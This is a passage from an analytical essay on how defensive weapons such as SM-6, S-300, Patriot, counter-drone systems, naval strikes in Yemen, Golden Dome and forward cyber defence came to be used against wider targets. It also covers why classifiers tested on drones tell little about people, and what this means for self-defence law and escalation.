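Carter's description of this as a "brand-new capability" was only partly true, because the older SM-2 already had a mode for attacking ships. NAVSEA's *Navy successfully tests new SM-6 capability* (2016) describes a test that January as proof that the Navy had carried the mode over to the SM-6. A year earlier, USNI News had asked a senior defence official about an anti-ship SM-6 and was told, "you will never get anyone to confirm that." The expansion was authorised, but the public learned of it late.

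In the test, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-6 off Hawaii and sank the decommissioned frigate Reuben James, according to Breaking Defense's *Anti-Aircraft Missile Sinks Ship* (2016). The result was useful evidence because the SM-6 has a smaller warhead than the Harpoon, the Navy's standard anti-ship missile, so it was reasonable to doubt its effect on a large hull. But the frigate was empty and could not defend itself or hide among merchant ships, as an enemy warship might. At 200 nautical miles, the firing ship has to rely on other sensors to detect and identify ships, and in 2016 the Navy had not revealed whether a radar aircraft could guide the missile to one.

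A warship's launch tubes are hard to reload, so the Navy wanted a missile that gives a captain more choices by working against both aircraft and ships. The change also means that every SM-6 fired at a ship leaves one fewer to stop an incoming missile. The admiral in charge of the programme spoke openly of "a shift to delivering offensive capability". None of the announced changes involved machine learning.

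### Russian S-300 missiles against cities

Russia's S-300 is a truck-mounted air-defence system with large, long-range missiles. In 2022 Russia began to fire them at targets on the ground. *Putin's Missile War* (Williams, 2023), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, links this to dwindling stocks of the long-range missiles that Russia had built for such attacks. Anti-aircraft missiles were plentiful by comparison. Ukraine, itself a party to the war, estimated that Russia might have 8,000 of them, and by early 2023 its defence ministry had counted more than 1,000 fired at land targets.

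When a crew fires an S-300 missile at an aircraft, a radar on the ground illuminates the target and the missile homes in on the reflection. TWZ's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine* explains that crews can rarely do this with a ground target. The missile must then rely on its motion sensors and radio corrections, which are accurate enough only for large areas. According to NV's *Russia's new tactic for bombarding Kyiv*, the Russians seem to have replaced the homing head with a satellite receiver that steers the missile to set coordinates, but the missile is still inaccurate.

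Distance makes the problem worse. Oleg Katkov, editor of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, told the Kyiv Independent (*Why promised Western air defense won't close all holes in Ukraine's sky*) that, according to Soviet data, such missiles are effective against ground targets only within 40 kilometres, where the Russians can still direct them. Williams gives an estimated range of 120 kilometres for the older type that Russia mostly used. If both figures are right, the area the missile can reach is nine times the area in which it is effective against a particular target.

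The southern city of Mykolaiv suffered many of these attacks. On 18 June 2022, according to Williams, twelve S-300 missiles hit a residential building, a window factory and a sausage plant there, injuring 16 people. He also lists three barrages in July, of six, nine and ten missiles, that hit houses, educational institutions, a shopping mall, a hotel and industrial sites. Williams judges that Russia used the missiles mostly in what appear to be indiscriminate attacks on civilian areas. Analysts also thought that S-300s had hit a humanitarian convoy near Zaporizhzhia, according to The Ghana Report's *Why is Russia using air defence missiles in ground attacks?* In the same article, a former British officer called this a wasteful use of missiles that aren't very accurate.

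The practice may have begun as a stopgap, but if Ukrainian estimates are right, it has outlasted the original shortage or at least become part of Russia's plans for coping with it. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses RM-48U Target Missiles in Strike on Ukraine* (2026) reported that wreckage from a January attack came from an RM-48U, a practice target for air-defence crews that Russia converts from expired S-300 and S-400 missiles. Ukraine's military intelligence expects Russia to produce more than 480 of them in 2026, up from just over 200 in 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles at Ukraine per month* (2026).

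No published order names the person who first approved the ground attacks, but this was almost certainly authorised expansion. A thousand launches are far too many for a few batteries to have improvised, and the S-300 already had a little-known ground-attack mode. AI had no known part in it, since a missile that flies to coordinates doesn't classify anything. Russia has accused Ukraine of also using the S-200, an older Soviet system, against ground targets. TWZ's *Is Ukraine Using Old S-200 SAMs In The Land-Attack Role?* found that the missile in a video of one claimed strike in Russia's Bryansk region looked much like an S-200.

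### Ukrainian Patriots near the front

Ukraine has used Patriot against the aircraft it was built to shoot down, but from unusual locations. According to the Kyiv Post, its makers expected batteries to stay in fixed positions and protect cities and important sites, and US doctrine was the same. From May 2023, Ukraine also drove some batteries towards the front and waited for Russian aircraft.

TWZ's *Aircraft Downed Inside Russia By Patriot System* reports that the Ukrainian Air Force confirmed to a Ukrainian outlet that a Patriot shot down three helicopters and two fighter jets over Bryansk on 13 May 2023. On 14 January 2024 another Patriot destroyed an A-50, a radar aircraft that spots targets and directs fighters, over the Sea of Azov, reportedly killing fifteen crew members. In TWZ's *U.S. Army Officer Confirms Russian A-50 Radar Jet Was Shot Down* (2024), Colonel Rosanna Clemente, a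 US Army air-defence officer, called this a "SAMbush", an ambush with surface-to-air missiles. She said the target was at the very edge of the missiles' range. TWZ estimated the distance at around 100 miles.

Clemente also recalled German instructors in Poland waking a Ukrainian battery in the middle of the night, marching it to a new position for a simulated battle and then marching it again. She had wondered why. The ambushes began a month later, which suggests that somebody had planned for them before the crews went home.

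The ambushes can reasonably be described as still defensive. Russian aircraft release glide bombs from well outside the range of a battery that stays beside the town it protects, so the battery has to move forward to reach the aircraft. The argument is less direct for the A-50, which drops no bombs, although Ukrainian officials say Russia uses these aircraft to direct missile and drone strikes. Each such step brings the defender closer to attacking the source of the fire.

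Germany, which had donated the truck-mounted launchers, was uneasy. Fakti.bg's *Washington and Berlin to Kiev* (2024), citing the German newspaper BILD, stated that Ukraine had used a German Patriot at least once for independent action, and that Berlin and Washington had threatened to stop supplying missiles if it happened again. Days later, Germany changed its position and approved the expanded use, a year after it had begun. On 31 May 2024 its defence minister described the decision to allow German weapons to hit military targets inside Russia as an adaptation to a changing situation. By 3 June Major General Christian Freuding, who led the German military's Ukraine centre, was calling Patriots "perfectly suited" to stopping the bombers over Russian territory, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Germany admits Ukrainian forces may use Patriot systems to down aircraft* (2024). He left the tactical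 decisions to Ukraine.

Operating near the front put the batteries at considerable risk. In March 2024 a Russian ballistic missile reportedly hit Patriot launchers about 20 miles from the front. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) noted that the Institute for the Study of War had not confirmed the loss, because the type of truck in the footage is used for ordinary transport as well as for carrying launchers. A forward battery is also unavailable to protect a city. Public accounts credit the ambushes to the crews' mobility and planning, and none attributes a shot to AI.

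The four cases widened different dimensions of scope:

| Dimension | Phalanx Block 1B | SM-6 | S-300 | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Boats, helicopters and drones added | Ships added | Buildings and built-up areas added | Aircraft, as before |
| Place | Slightly farther from the ship | More than 200 nautical miles away | Ukrainian cities | Russian airspace and the Sea of Azov |
| Time | When something approaches | Possibly before the enemy fires | Whenever commanders choose | When an aircraft comes within reach of the ambush |
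| Trigger | An operator's judgement from an image | A report of a ship's position | Coordinates chosen in advance | Presence within range, even if no defended site is under attack |
| Effect | May kill a boat's crew | Can sink a warship | Destroys whatever the missile happens to hit | Also removes bombers and radar aircraft from later attacks |
| Authority | Tighter for the new targets | Navy commanders | Russian commanders | Ukrainian commanders, under pressure from suppliers |

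### From drones to people

The possible reuse of counter-drone equipment is more worrying because soldiers can carry it anywhere. A counter-drone rifle sight combines a camera with a small computer. The soldier marks a target, the software tracks it and calculates how far ahead to aim, and the sight releases the shot when the barrel lines up. This calculation doesn't require the target to be flying. If the soldier points the sight at a person, the target and the effect change, and the place may change too, but the soldier still decides to fire.

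Sentry guns need no such conversion, because their designers meant them to target people. Their scope can widen when an army moves them. A gun that reacts to heat and movement might make few mistakes in a mined border strip where nobody has a reason to walk. If the army moves it to the edge of a village, most of the people it detects will be harmless, even though its software is the same. C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, is a reassuring precedent, because its list of targets became shorter when it moved ashore.

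No well-sourced public account appears to document a counter-drone sight's change from use against drones to use against people, including who approved the change and what harm resulted. The newest equipment in Ukraine includes interceptor drones that ram attack drones or explode beside them. Some use machine learning to steer by camera in the last seconds, and automated turrets use similar software to aim a machine gun. As of October 2026, there seems to be no reliable evidence that anyone has redirected the AI guidance in either kind of system from drones to people or vehicles.

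That is weak reassurance, since front-line units modify equipment without announcing it and videos rarely show which software aimed a shot. Another explanation for the lack of cases is that both armies have many drones built to attack soldiers and vehicles, so they have little reason to use interceptors against those targets. The S-300 case suggests that this could change if the usual weapons ran out.

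### Why tests on drones do not carry over

If a unit did redirect a learned system, its record against drones would be a poor guide. Suppose that engineers train a classifier to sort camera images into drones, birds and aeroplanes. For each image the software calculates a raw score for every class, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

share for a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the classes

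Raw scores of 2 for a drone, 0.5 for a bird and −1 for an aeroplane give about 79%, 17% and 4%. Now suppose that the camera sees a crouching soldier, who resembles none of the three, and every score falls by ten, to −8, −9.5 and −11. The percentages stay exactly the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The display would still read "drone, 79%". That figure means only that "drone" was the best of three bad answers. (The scores are invented, and a real classifier might give the soldier any set of percentages.)

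A careful developer would add a "none of these" class or a check for unfamiliar images, but these safeguards also need to be tested on images of people and vehicles. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test images of drones, its true error rate on similar images is probably below 0.1%. That test doesn't measure its error rate on people if none of the images shows a person. A system that has learned to find dark shapes against the sky may also do badly when the background is mud and trees.

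Retraining the classifier on people would solve only part of the problem. An attack drone over a base is usually a legitimate target because of what it is, but a person may be a civilian, a medic, a wounded soldier or someone trying to surrender. In a village of 100 people, five of them fighters, a perfect detector of people would flag all 100, including 95 who are not legitimate targets. Vehicles raise the same difficulty, since an army and a farmer may drive the same model of pickup truck.

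An older system with fixed rules can be safer when it meets a new kind of target. A gun programmed not to engage anything slower than 100 metres a second will not fire automatically at a person on foot, whatever other errors its software makes. A learned classifier offers no such guarantee unless engineers add a separate limit.

### Ordinary adaptation and lost evidence

Soldiers have long used weapons for jobs the designers didn't foresee, and an army that refused to do so would lose people needlessly. If Ukraine had kept every Patriot beside a power station, Russian bombers could have operated freely. The naval analyst Eric Wertheim told USNI News that the Navy wanted flexibility from a limited number of missile tubes. On this view, such reuse shows that commanders are competent, and a rule against it would mostly burden the side that obeyed it.

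The objection is that militaries accept a weapon based on tests against particular targets in particular conditions. When the target changes, some of that evidence no longer applies, but the weapon keeps its good reputation. Whether the law then requires a new review is a separate question from whether anyone knows how the weapon will behave.

How much of the existing evidence about a system still applies to a new use depends on the change. Most of it still applied in the Patriot ambushes, because the system was still tracking and hitting aircraft, though at extreme range and in airspace with a different mix of traffic. The Navy gathered new evidence for the SM-6 by sinking a ship, and it added a new sensor and a human decision to Phalanx before including boats among its targets. These cases are good reasons to treat reuse as normal when someone does the extra work. If a drone classifier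 were used on people, almost none of its existing evidence would apply, and the crew might not notice because the screen would look the same.

The S-300 attacks fit the objection less well than they first seem to. Soviet data had already shown how inaccurate the missile was against ground targets, and any battery commander could have seen where the first salvoes landed in Mykolaiv. More tests would have confirmed what Russia could easily have known. Only an order not to fire such missiles into cities would have protected Mykolaiv's residents.

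## From stopping attacks to striking their source

Ukraine's Patriot crews drove towards the front to target Russian aircraft because they could not stop every bomb once it had been released. The same reasoning applies to the launcher on the ground, the depot that supplies it and the command post that orders the launch. A defender who follows it attacks targets on enemy territory that may threaten nobody at that moment, usually with bombs or cruise missiles instead of the weapon that guards the ship or base. The defensive system's sensors can help to find these targets, and its shrinking stock of interceptors can be the reason for attacking them.

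### The price and supply of interceptors

In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who led the US Navy's surface forces, disclosed what his ships had fired in 15 months of fighting the Houthis. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 of the newer SM-6, 160 shells from five-inch guns and 20 missiles of two other types. Published prices differ, so the table uses both the lower ones from *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) and the higher ones from Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*.

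| Missile | Fired | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2 | 120 | $2 million to $2.5 million | $240 million to $300 million |
| SM-6 | 80 | $4 million to $4.3 million | $320 million to $344 million |
| Both | 200 | | $560 million to $644 million |

The other 20 were Evolved Sea Sparrows, at about $2 million each, and SM-3s, at up to $28.7 million each. The Navy did not say how many there were of each, so the 20 could have cost $40 million or several times that. By spring 2024 the Navy said it had to replace nearly $1 billion in munitions, according to The National Interest's *Destroying Houthi and Iranian Missiles Has Cost $1 Billion*. That figure presumably covers more than these missiles.

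*Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, puts the cost of Houthi drones and missiles at between $30,000 and $1 million each, so the defenders paid between two and 100 times as much as the attackers in each engagement. In one barrage in January 2024, the Houthis launched 24 drones and missiles. The Washington Times (2024) cites an estimate that, if British forces shot down a third of them, the Americans spent about $17 million stopping the rest, or roughly $1 million each.

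CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* warns that comparing an interceptor's price with its target's can mislead, because the price matters less than the damage the interceptor prevents. If a drone has a one in ten chance of doing $100 million of damage to a ship, stopping it saves $10 million on average, so a $2 million missile is a bargain even if the drone cost $2,000.

This answers the complaint about money, but it doesn't produce more missiles. Factories made about 125 SM-6s a year, according to Responsible Statecraft, with a plan to reach 300 by 2028. The 80 the Navy fired used up nearly eight months of production. By the same article's count, the Navy received no new SM-2s between January 2024 and June 2025.

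A single ship can run out much sooner. Suppose a destroyer carries 60 air-defence missiles and fires two at each incoming weapon. After a raid of 24 weapons, it has 12 missiles left, enough for six more weapons. Once those are gone, it has to sail to a port to reload, which leaves a gap in the defence even if the attacker hasn't hit anything.

Commanders can compare a strike with continued interception in the same terms. If each incoming weapon takes k interceptors that cost c each, and a strike prevents n launches on average, the strike is cheaper when:

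cost of the strike < n × k × c

If defenders fire two SM-2s at each target, and each missile costs $2 million, a strike that uses $4 million of munitions pays for itself by preventing one launch. Destroying a launcher that would have fired ten times saves $40 million and, more importantly, 20 interceptors.

The least certain part of this calculation is n, the number of launches a strike prevents. The enemy can bring up another launcher, fire its remaining missiles before it loses them, or launch more in revenge, so n may be zero or negative. A commander knows the price and stock of interceptors almost exactly but can only guess at n, which favours striking. Cheaper interceptors weaken the case for a strike. Task & Purpose reported that by mid-2024 the Navy was using less expensive Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles against drones. If each launch takes two interceptors at $200,000 each, the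 same $4 million strike would have to prevent ten launches to break even.

### Attacks on launchers in US doctrine

American doctrine already provided for such strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (JP 3-01, 2017) describes the counterair mission as neutralising or destroying enemy aircraft and missiles "both before and after launch". It divides the mission into defensive and offensive counterair. Defensive counterair covers direct defence against weapons that threaten friendly forces, including shooting them down. Offensive counterair includes suppressing enemy air defences and "attack operations", which hit aircraft, missiles and what supports them on the ground.

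The publication then rejoins the two parts, describing integrated air and missile defence in a theatre of war as defensive counterair supported by attack operations. A raid on a missile depot is thus an offensive operation that belongs to missile defence. The 2017 edition also added a discussion of how cyber operations can support the same mission, as C4ISRNET's *Joint Staff links cyber ops to countering air, missile threats* (2017) reported. A new edition replaced it on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

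Under the doctrine, planners can move from interception to strikes without calling the result a new mission, although the authority to strike still comes from rules of engagement and political leaders. Doctrine also assigns the two jobs to different forces. Older Army manuals left attacks before launch to special forces, aviation and artillery, while air-defence units dealt with anything already in flight. The scope of the whole defence can therefore widen considerably without any change in what Patriot batteries do.

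A paper from the Atlantic Council argues for attacking "left of launch", meaning before a missile is fired, on the ground that a launch is the last link in a long chain and every earlier link is vulnerable. The 1991 Gulf War suggests that vulnerable links can still be very hard to find. Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia while coalition aircraft and special forces searched the desert for the trucks that launched them. An American survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, though the search may have reduced the number of launches.

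### From a radar track to a launch point

Sensors have made the search easier for some weapons. A radar that guides an interceptor measures a projectile's position and speed. Without air resistance, the height of an unpowered projectile t seconds from now is:

height = h + vt − ½gt²

Here h is its present height, v its upward speed and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The projectile is at ground level when the height is zero, so:

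t = (v ± √(v² + 2gh)) / g

The positive answer is the time until the projectile lands. The negative answer is the time since somebody fired it. Suppose a mortar shell is 1,000 metres up, climbing at 100 metres a second and moving over the ground at 200. It will land in 27.8 seconds, 5.6 kilometres further on. It left the ground 7.4 seconds ago, 1.5 kilometres back. A base needs the first answer to decide whether to shoot at the shell, and the second requires no further measurement. (Real systems also correct for air resistance.)

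The method fails for drones and cruise missiles, which can change direction. A radar track shows only where the defender first detected them, and finding the launch site takes satellites, aircraft or intelligence from the ground. Even an exact launch location goes out of date once the launcher moves. A launcher driving off at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 3 square kilometres after two minutes, and about 79 after ten. Defenders who want to hit it have to pass on the data and approve the strike quickly, so the people who choose ground targets come under the same time pressure as air-defence crews.

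Shared networks remove much of the delay. AMAC's *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, a newsletter article from an American advocacy group, describes an exercise in which the US Army used IBCS, a command system that connects sensors and weapons from different makers, to send radar data good enough for targeting across about 9,000 miles over a military satellite network. The exercise concerned defence, but a network that can send a missile's track to an interceptor battery can also send the missile's launch point to a bomber squadron.

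Machine learning has already played a part in this shift. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and that people checked its suggestions. The software made one kind of target easier to find after the president had decided to strike Yemen. This is better evidence that AI can help widen a defence than anything in the interception record, because the ships' weapons used conventional automation.

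### The Red Sea from 2023 to 2025

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down missiles and drones that the Houthis had launched northwards, possibly at Israel. A month later the Houthis seized the cargo ship Galaxy Leader and began to attack merchant shipping. They said they were targeting ships linked to Israel in support of the Palestinians in Gaza, but they also hit ships with no obvious link. On 18 December the United States announced Operation Prosperity Guardian, a coalition to protect shipping in the southern Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden.

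At first the warships fired at weapons coming towards them or the ships they protected. On 31 December American helicopters answered a distress call from the container ship Maersk Hangzhou, came under fire from small boats and sank three of them, killing their crews. The defence had widened from destroying weapons to killing the people who used them, though only during an attack.

On 10 January 2024 the UN Security Council demanded that the attacks stop and noted states' right to defend their vessels, but it did not authorise force in Yemen. On the night of 11–12 January American and British forces struck more than 60 targets there, including radars, launch sites and stores of missiles and drones. Both governments relied on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. The Americans cited attacks on their warships and on commercial vessels,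 and the British cited an attack on the destroyer HMS Diamond. Russia replied that the right to defend ships did not extend to bombing Yemen. At home, President Biden relied on his constitutional powers as commander-in-chief, and members of Congress from both parties objected that he had not sought their approval.

Washington kept the strikes formally separate from Prosperity Guardian, so a country could help protect ships without joining the bombing. A week into the campaign, Biden acknowledged that the strikes were not stopping the Houthis but said the bombing would continue. Over the following months, American forces hit missiles that they said were ready to fire, and on 16 October 2024 B-2 bombers struck underground weapons stores. The targets became less directly connected to any particular attack at sea.

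The Houthis paused their attacks on ships after a ceasefire in Gaza in January 2025, but in March announced they would resume them against Israeli vessels. On 15 March, before they had hit another merchant ship, President Trump began a much larger campaign, Operation Rough Rider. He said its purpose was to protect American shipping, aircraft and warships and to restore freedom of navigation. By the end of April the Pentagon counted more than 1,000 targets, including air defences, weapons factories and Houthi leaders.

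On 17 April American aircraft bombed the fuel port of Ras Isa. Central Command said it wanted to cut off the Houthis' fuel and the money they made from it. The Houthi authorities reported more than 70 deaths there, and said that a strike on 28 April killed 68 people in a detention centre for African migrants. Oman announced a truce on 6 May, in which the Houthis promised to stop attacking American ships. The promise did not cover Israel or other countries' ships. In July the Houthis sank two bulk carriers, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, neither of which had a naval escort.

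Every step in this sequence was authorised expansion, because two presidents ordered and announced the strikes. The case for the first strikes rested on attacks in progress and the weapons used in them. By April 2025, a fuel port could be a target because it earned money for the side that launched the weapons, even though the stated purpose of the strikes had hardly changed.

### Aspides

The European Union responded to the same attacks with a narrower mandate. It launched Operation Aspides on 19 February 2024. Under the founding decision, published on EUR-Lex, the operation is to accompany vessels, monitor the area and protect ships "against multi-domain attacks at sea", and it should remain defensive. Its ships may shoot down a missile but may not hit the launcher on shore.

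Even with that limit, the mission could cause harm. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an unidentified drone that turned out to be American, and the drone survived only because of technical faults. The incident resulted from misidentification, not from a change in the mission's mandate.

A 2025 amendment widened the Aspides mission's scope to include collecting information on arms trafficking and on "shadow fleets", tankers that evade sanctions, according to EUR-Lex. Baird Maritime's *European Council updates mandates of Aspides and Atalanta naval operations* reports that more information-gathering tasks were added later. This information could help a partner that carries out strikes, but Aspides itself gained no new right to use force. In an October 2026 interview, its commander, Admiral Vasileios Gryparis, told Sky News Arabia's *قائد "أسبيدس" يكشف بالأرقام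 طبيعة التهديدات في البحر الأحمر وباب المندب* (2026) that the security situation remained volatile and hard to predict. He insisted that the mandate was still purely defensive and that more ships would not change it, according to Lebanon24's *قائد أسبيدس* (2026).

By then Aspides had received more than 2,760 requests for protection and closely protected more than 800 ships. It had done much of this with few warships. The Maritime Executive's *EU Extends Red Sea Protection Effort Until 2027* (2026) counted three in the operation in February 2026. After the French navy rescued the crew of the burning tanker Sounion in August 2024, Aspides guarded the salvage ships that towed the tanker away with about a million barrels of oil on board.

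The shortage of ships became serious when the Houthis resumed attacks in 2026. In July, Aspides advised ships linked to the United States, Israel or Saudi Arabia to avoid the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden (Mavraganis, *Επιχείρηση «Ασπίδες»*, 2026). The mission had six warships when the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called for the ten originally planned (The Maritime Executive, *EU's Top Diplomat Calls for Bigger Naval Force in the Red Sea*). She said merchant ships were waiting for escorts that the EU could not supply (quoted in Il Giornale, *Allarme nel Mar Rosso, l'Ue non ha abbastanza navi*). By 12 October, member states had pledged only two more warships (Euronews, *EU struggles to ramp up Red Sea mission as Houthis escalate attacks*, 2026).

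It is hard to say which approach worked better. The American strikes destroyed weapons and may have pushed the Houthis into the truce of May 2025, but the truce protected mainly American ships. Aspides got hundreds of ships through but did not try to reduce the number of attacks. It also worked in waters where the Americans were destroying launchers, so nobody can tell how many missiles it would have faced without those strikes. The longest quiet periods followed ceasefires in Gaza. The Houthis paused after the January 2025 ceasefire and, as of February 2026, had not attacked a ship since September 2025, shortly before the next ceasefire. Politics in Gaza seems to explain the timing better than either naval operation does.

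Saudi Arabia has since followed the United States in striking the source of attacks. The coalition it leads in Yemen resumed fighting the Houthis in July 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Saudi coalition says struck Yemen port city, Houthis threaten retaliation*, 2026). On 20 November the coalition said it had destroyed six workshops that made parts for missile and drone launchers, disabled a supply depot and struck the port of Hodeidah (Shafaq News, *Saudi Coalition targets Houthi sites in Sanaa, Hodeidah*, 2026). A coalition spokesman said the aim was to neutralise "the sources of threats" to civilians (The Times of Israel, *Saudi-led coalition says targeted Yemen's Hodeida, other attacks 'ongoing'*, 2026).

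In this case the "source" included the main port through which food reaches northern Yemen. The coalition said it had hit facilities used to smuggle weapons, and Yemen's information minister said the port still worked, according to MarineLink's *Saudi Forces Strike Hodeidah Port as Houthis Warn Airlines Away From Airspace* (2026). Four days later Aspides repeated that its own operations were strictly defensive, according to *EU's Aspides Mission Clarifies Defensive Role in Red Sea* (2026) from the Yemeni outlet المنتصف نت.

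### Golden Dome

The US plan for defending its own territory also includes attacking missiles before launch. President Trump's order of 27 January 2025 called for a missile shield, now named Golden Dome, including the means to defeat missile attacks before launch and in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines are burning.

Intercepting a missile in its boost phase and attacking it before launch need different permissions. A boost-phase interceptor hits a missile already in flight, probably over the country that fired it. If the boost phase lasts three or four minutes and detection and the interceptor's flight take most of that, there will be no time to consult the president, so he would have to give permission in advance. An attack before launch leaves more time but relies on a prediction that the missile will be fired. The order covers "peer, near-peer, and rogue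 adversaries", which includes Russia and China. A mistaken strike on a Russian launcher could start a nuclear war, a far greater harm than killing the people in a truck misidentified as a Houthi launcher.

By late 2026 the programme was making progress on its less contentious parts. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has divided it into two stages. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to protect against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add new technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that the Pentagon has opened a first site and tested the command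 network twice.

Golden Dome's cost and funding remain in dispute. Guetlein puts the price at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the whole order. In November senators criticised the Pentagon's reliance on one-time funds and asked for an independent estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

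Guetlein has said that the Pentagon has space-based interceptors, radars, command systems and "some munitions" under contract. He keeps the design largely secret to avoid warning adversaries, so it is unclear whether anyone is building new weapons to strike missiles before launch or whether the Pentagon expects to use existing bombers and missiles. Shephard Media's *Golden Dome for America hits one-year mark* found that the authorities and policies for operating the system were also unsettled. The system might one day recommend an attack on another country's missiles, so who may approve such an attack is at least as important as the hardware.

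### Cyber defence inside other networks

Defenders of computer networks have moved in the same direction. Blocking hostile traffic at the edge of a network leaves other people's machines alone, but it does not end the attack, because the attacker can cheaply try again from a new address. The obvious next step is to disable the machine sending the traffic, but that machine usually belongs to a third party and is often in another country.

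The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy committed it to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source even when the activity falls short of armed conflict. That year, Congress also approved action in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them was carrying out an active, systematic and continuing campaign of cyberattacks.

The label covers two very different kinds of operation, both planned by people. In "hunt forward" missions, American teams search a partner's networks for intruders at the partner's invitation. On the day of the November 2018 congressional elections, by contrast, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts.

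Supporters of striking the source argue that a defender who waits for each intrusion will always be late. But to disrupt an attack at short notice, a team has to get into the foreign network beforehand and stay there. It therefore intrudes without an attack to respond to, and the network's owner cannot tell whether it is there to defend or to prepare an attack.

Japan's parliament passed a narrower law on active cyber defence on 16 May 2025. The law lets the government collect technical data, such as addresses, from traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan. The government may not read the content of messages or monitor purely domestic traffic. Police may access and disable a server, in Japan or abroad, that is taking part in a serious attack. The armed forces may do the same on the prime minister's order if the attack is especially sophisticated and organised.

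An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, though officials can inform it afterwards in an emergency. Action against a foreign server also requires consultation with the foreign minister. The government planned to have the whole law in operation by 2027. On paper, these limits define when an operation may begin and who may approve it more strictly than defend forward does. How much they matter will probably depend on the emergency exception, since most cyberattacks can be made to look urgent.

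An automatic version may exist. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told Wired that a program called MonsterMind would look for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack, block it and potentially strike back with no person involved. The agency did not confirm this, and no published document shows the strike-back feature in use. If such a program existed, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not cover it, because the directive exempts cyber systems.

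Snowden's main worry was misattribution, since an attacker in one country can route an attack through computers in another. Unlike a mortar shell, which can be traced back to where it was fired, malicious traffic may come from a machine the attacker has hijacked. Suppose that software identifies the sending machine correctly 99% of the time, but attackers own only 10% of those machines. Out of 100 automatic responses, about 10 would hit the attacker's own equipment and about 90 would hit somebody else's. Disabling a hijacked computer is tempting because it might still stop the attack, but the computer may belong to an uninvolved party, such as a hospital.

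People have also blamed the wrong attacker, or come close to it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California, helped by a young Israeli. In 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The Russians who wrote it had planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Investigators identified the real attackers in both cases because they had time to investigate, whereas an automatic response is designed to act without taking that time.

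### Self-defence and its limits

The legal case for striking the source rests on necessity and proportionality. A state under repeated attack does not have to wait for each missile, and if interception cannot protect its ships for long, destroying the launchers may be the only effective defence. The Houthis had claimed many of their attacks and threatened more. A strike on an isolated launcher may also kill fewer people than one missile that reaches a crowded ship. Supporters can point to the merchant ships waiting for a European escort as a consequence of refusing to strike launchers.

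In a similar case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that US attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not lawful self-defence. The US Navy was protecting tankers in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, and destroyed the platforms after a missile hit one tanker and a mine damaged an American frigate. Washington said the platforms were helping Iran to attack ships. The court found too little proof that Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine, and it noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms.

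The first strikes on Yemen meet that test much better than the strikes on the oil platforms did, because the Houthis were clearly responsible and the launch sites were obviously linked to the attacks. The bombing of Ras Isa is much harder to justify. American lawyers have long held that forces may attack resources that sustain an enemy's war effort, but many other governments and scholars require a closer connection to the fighting. Even if the port was a lawful target in an armed conflict, the right to stop missiles in flight did not extend to bombing it.

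There is also the practical objection that a campaign to weaken an enemy's capacity to attack has no natural end, because the enemy keeps rebuilding. A ship's crew, by contrast, can stop intercepting when nothing is coming towards it. Rough Rider hit more than 1,000 targets, and within about ten weeks of the truce the Houthis had sunk two ships. A government could conclude from that either that the strikes had failed or that it had stopped them too soon.

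## Escalation between opposing forces

A strike on a launch site gives the enemy a reason to hit back, and even a weapon bought purely for defence can make a neighbour feel less safe. Opponents can see a missile battery but not its crew's orders, so they tend to judge it by what it could do. When one side widens the scope of its defences, the other may therefore read the change as preparation for an attack.

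### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Even when no state wants a war, the steps one state takes to protect itself leave others less secure. They arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer than before.

Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. He argued that it depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, given the geography and technology of the time, and whether states that want only to defend themselves buy different weapons from states that want to attack.

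| | Defensive and offensive weapons look alike | They look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking is easier | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | Attack is tempting, but an arms build-up gives warning of it |
| Defending is easier | The dilemma exists, but states can protect themselves without threatening each other much | The safest case: a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful |

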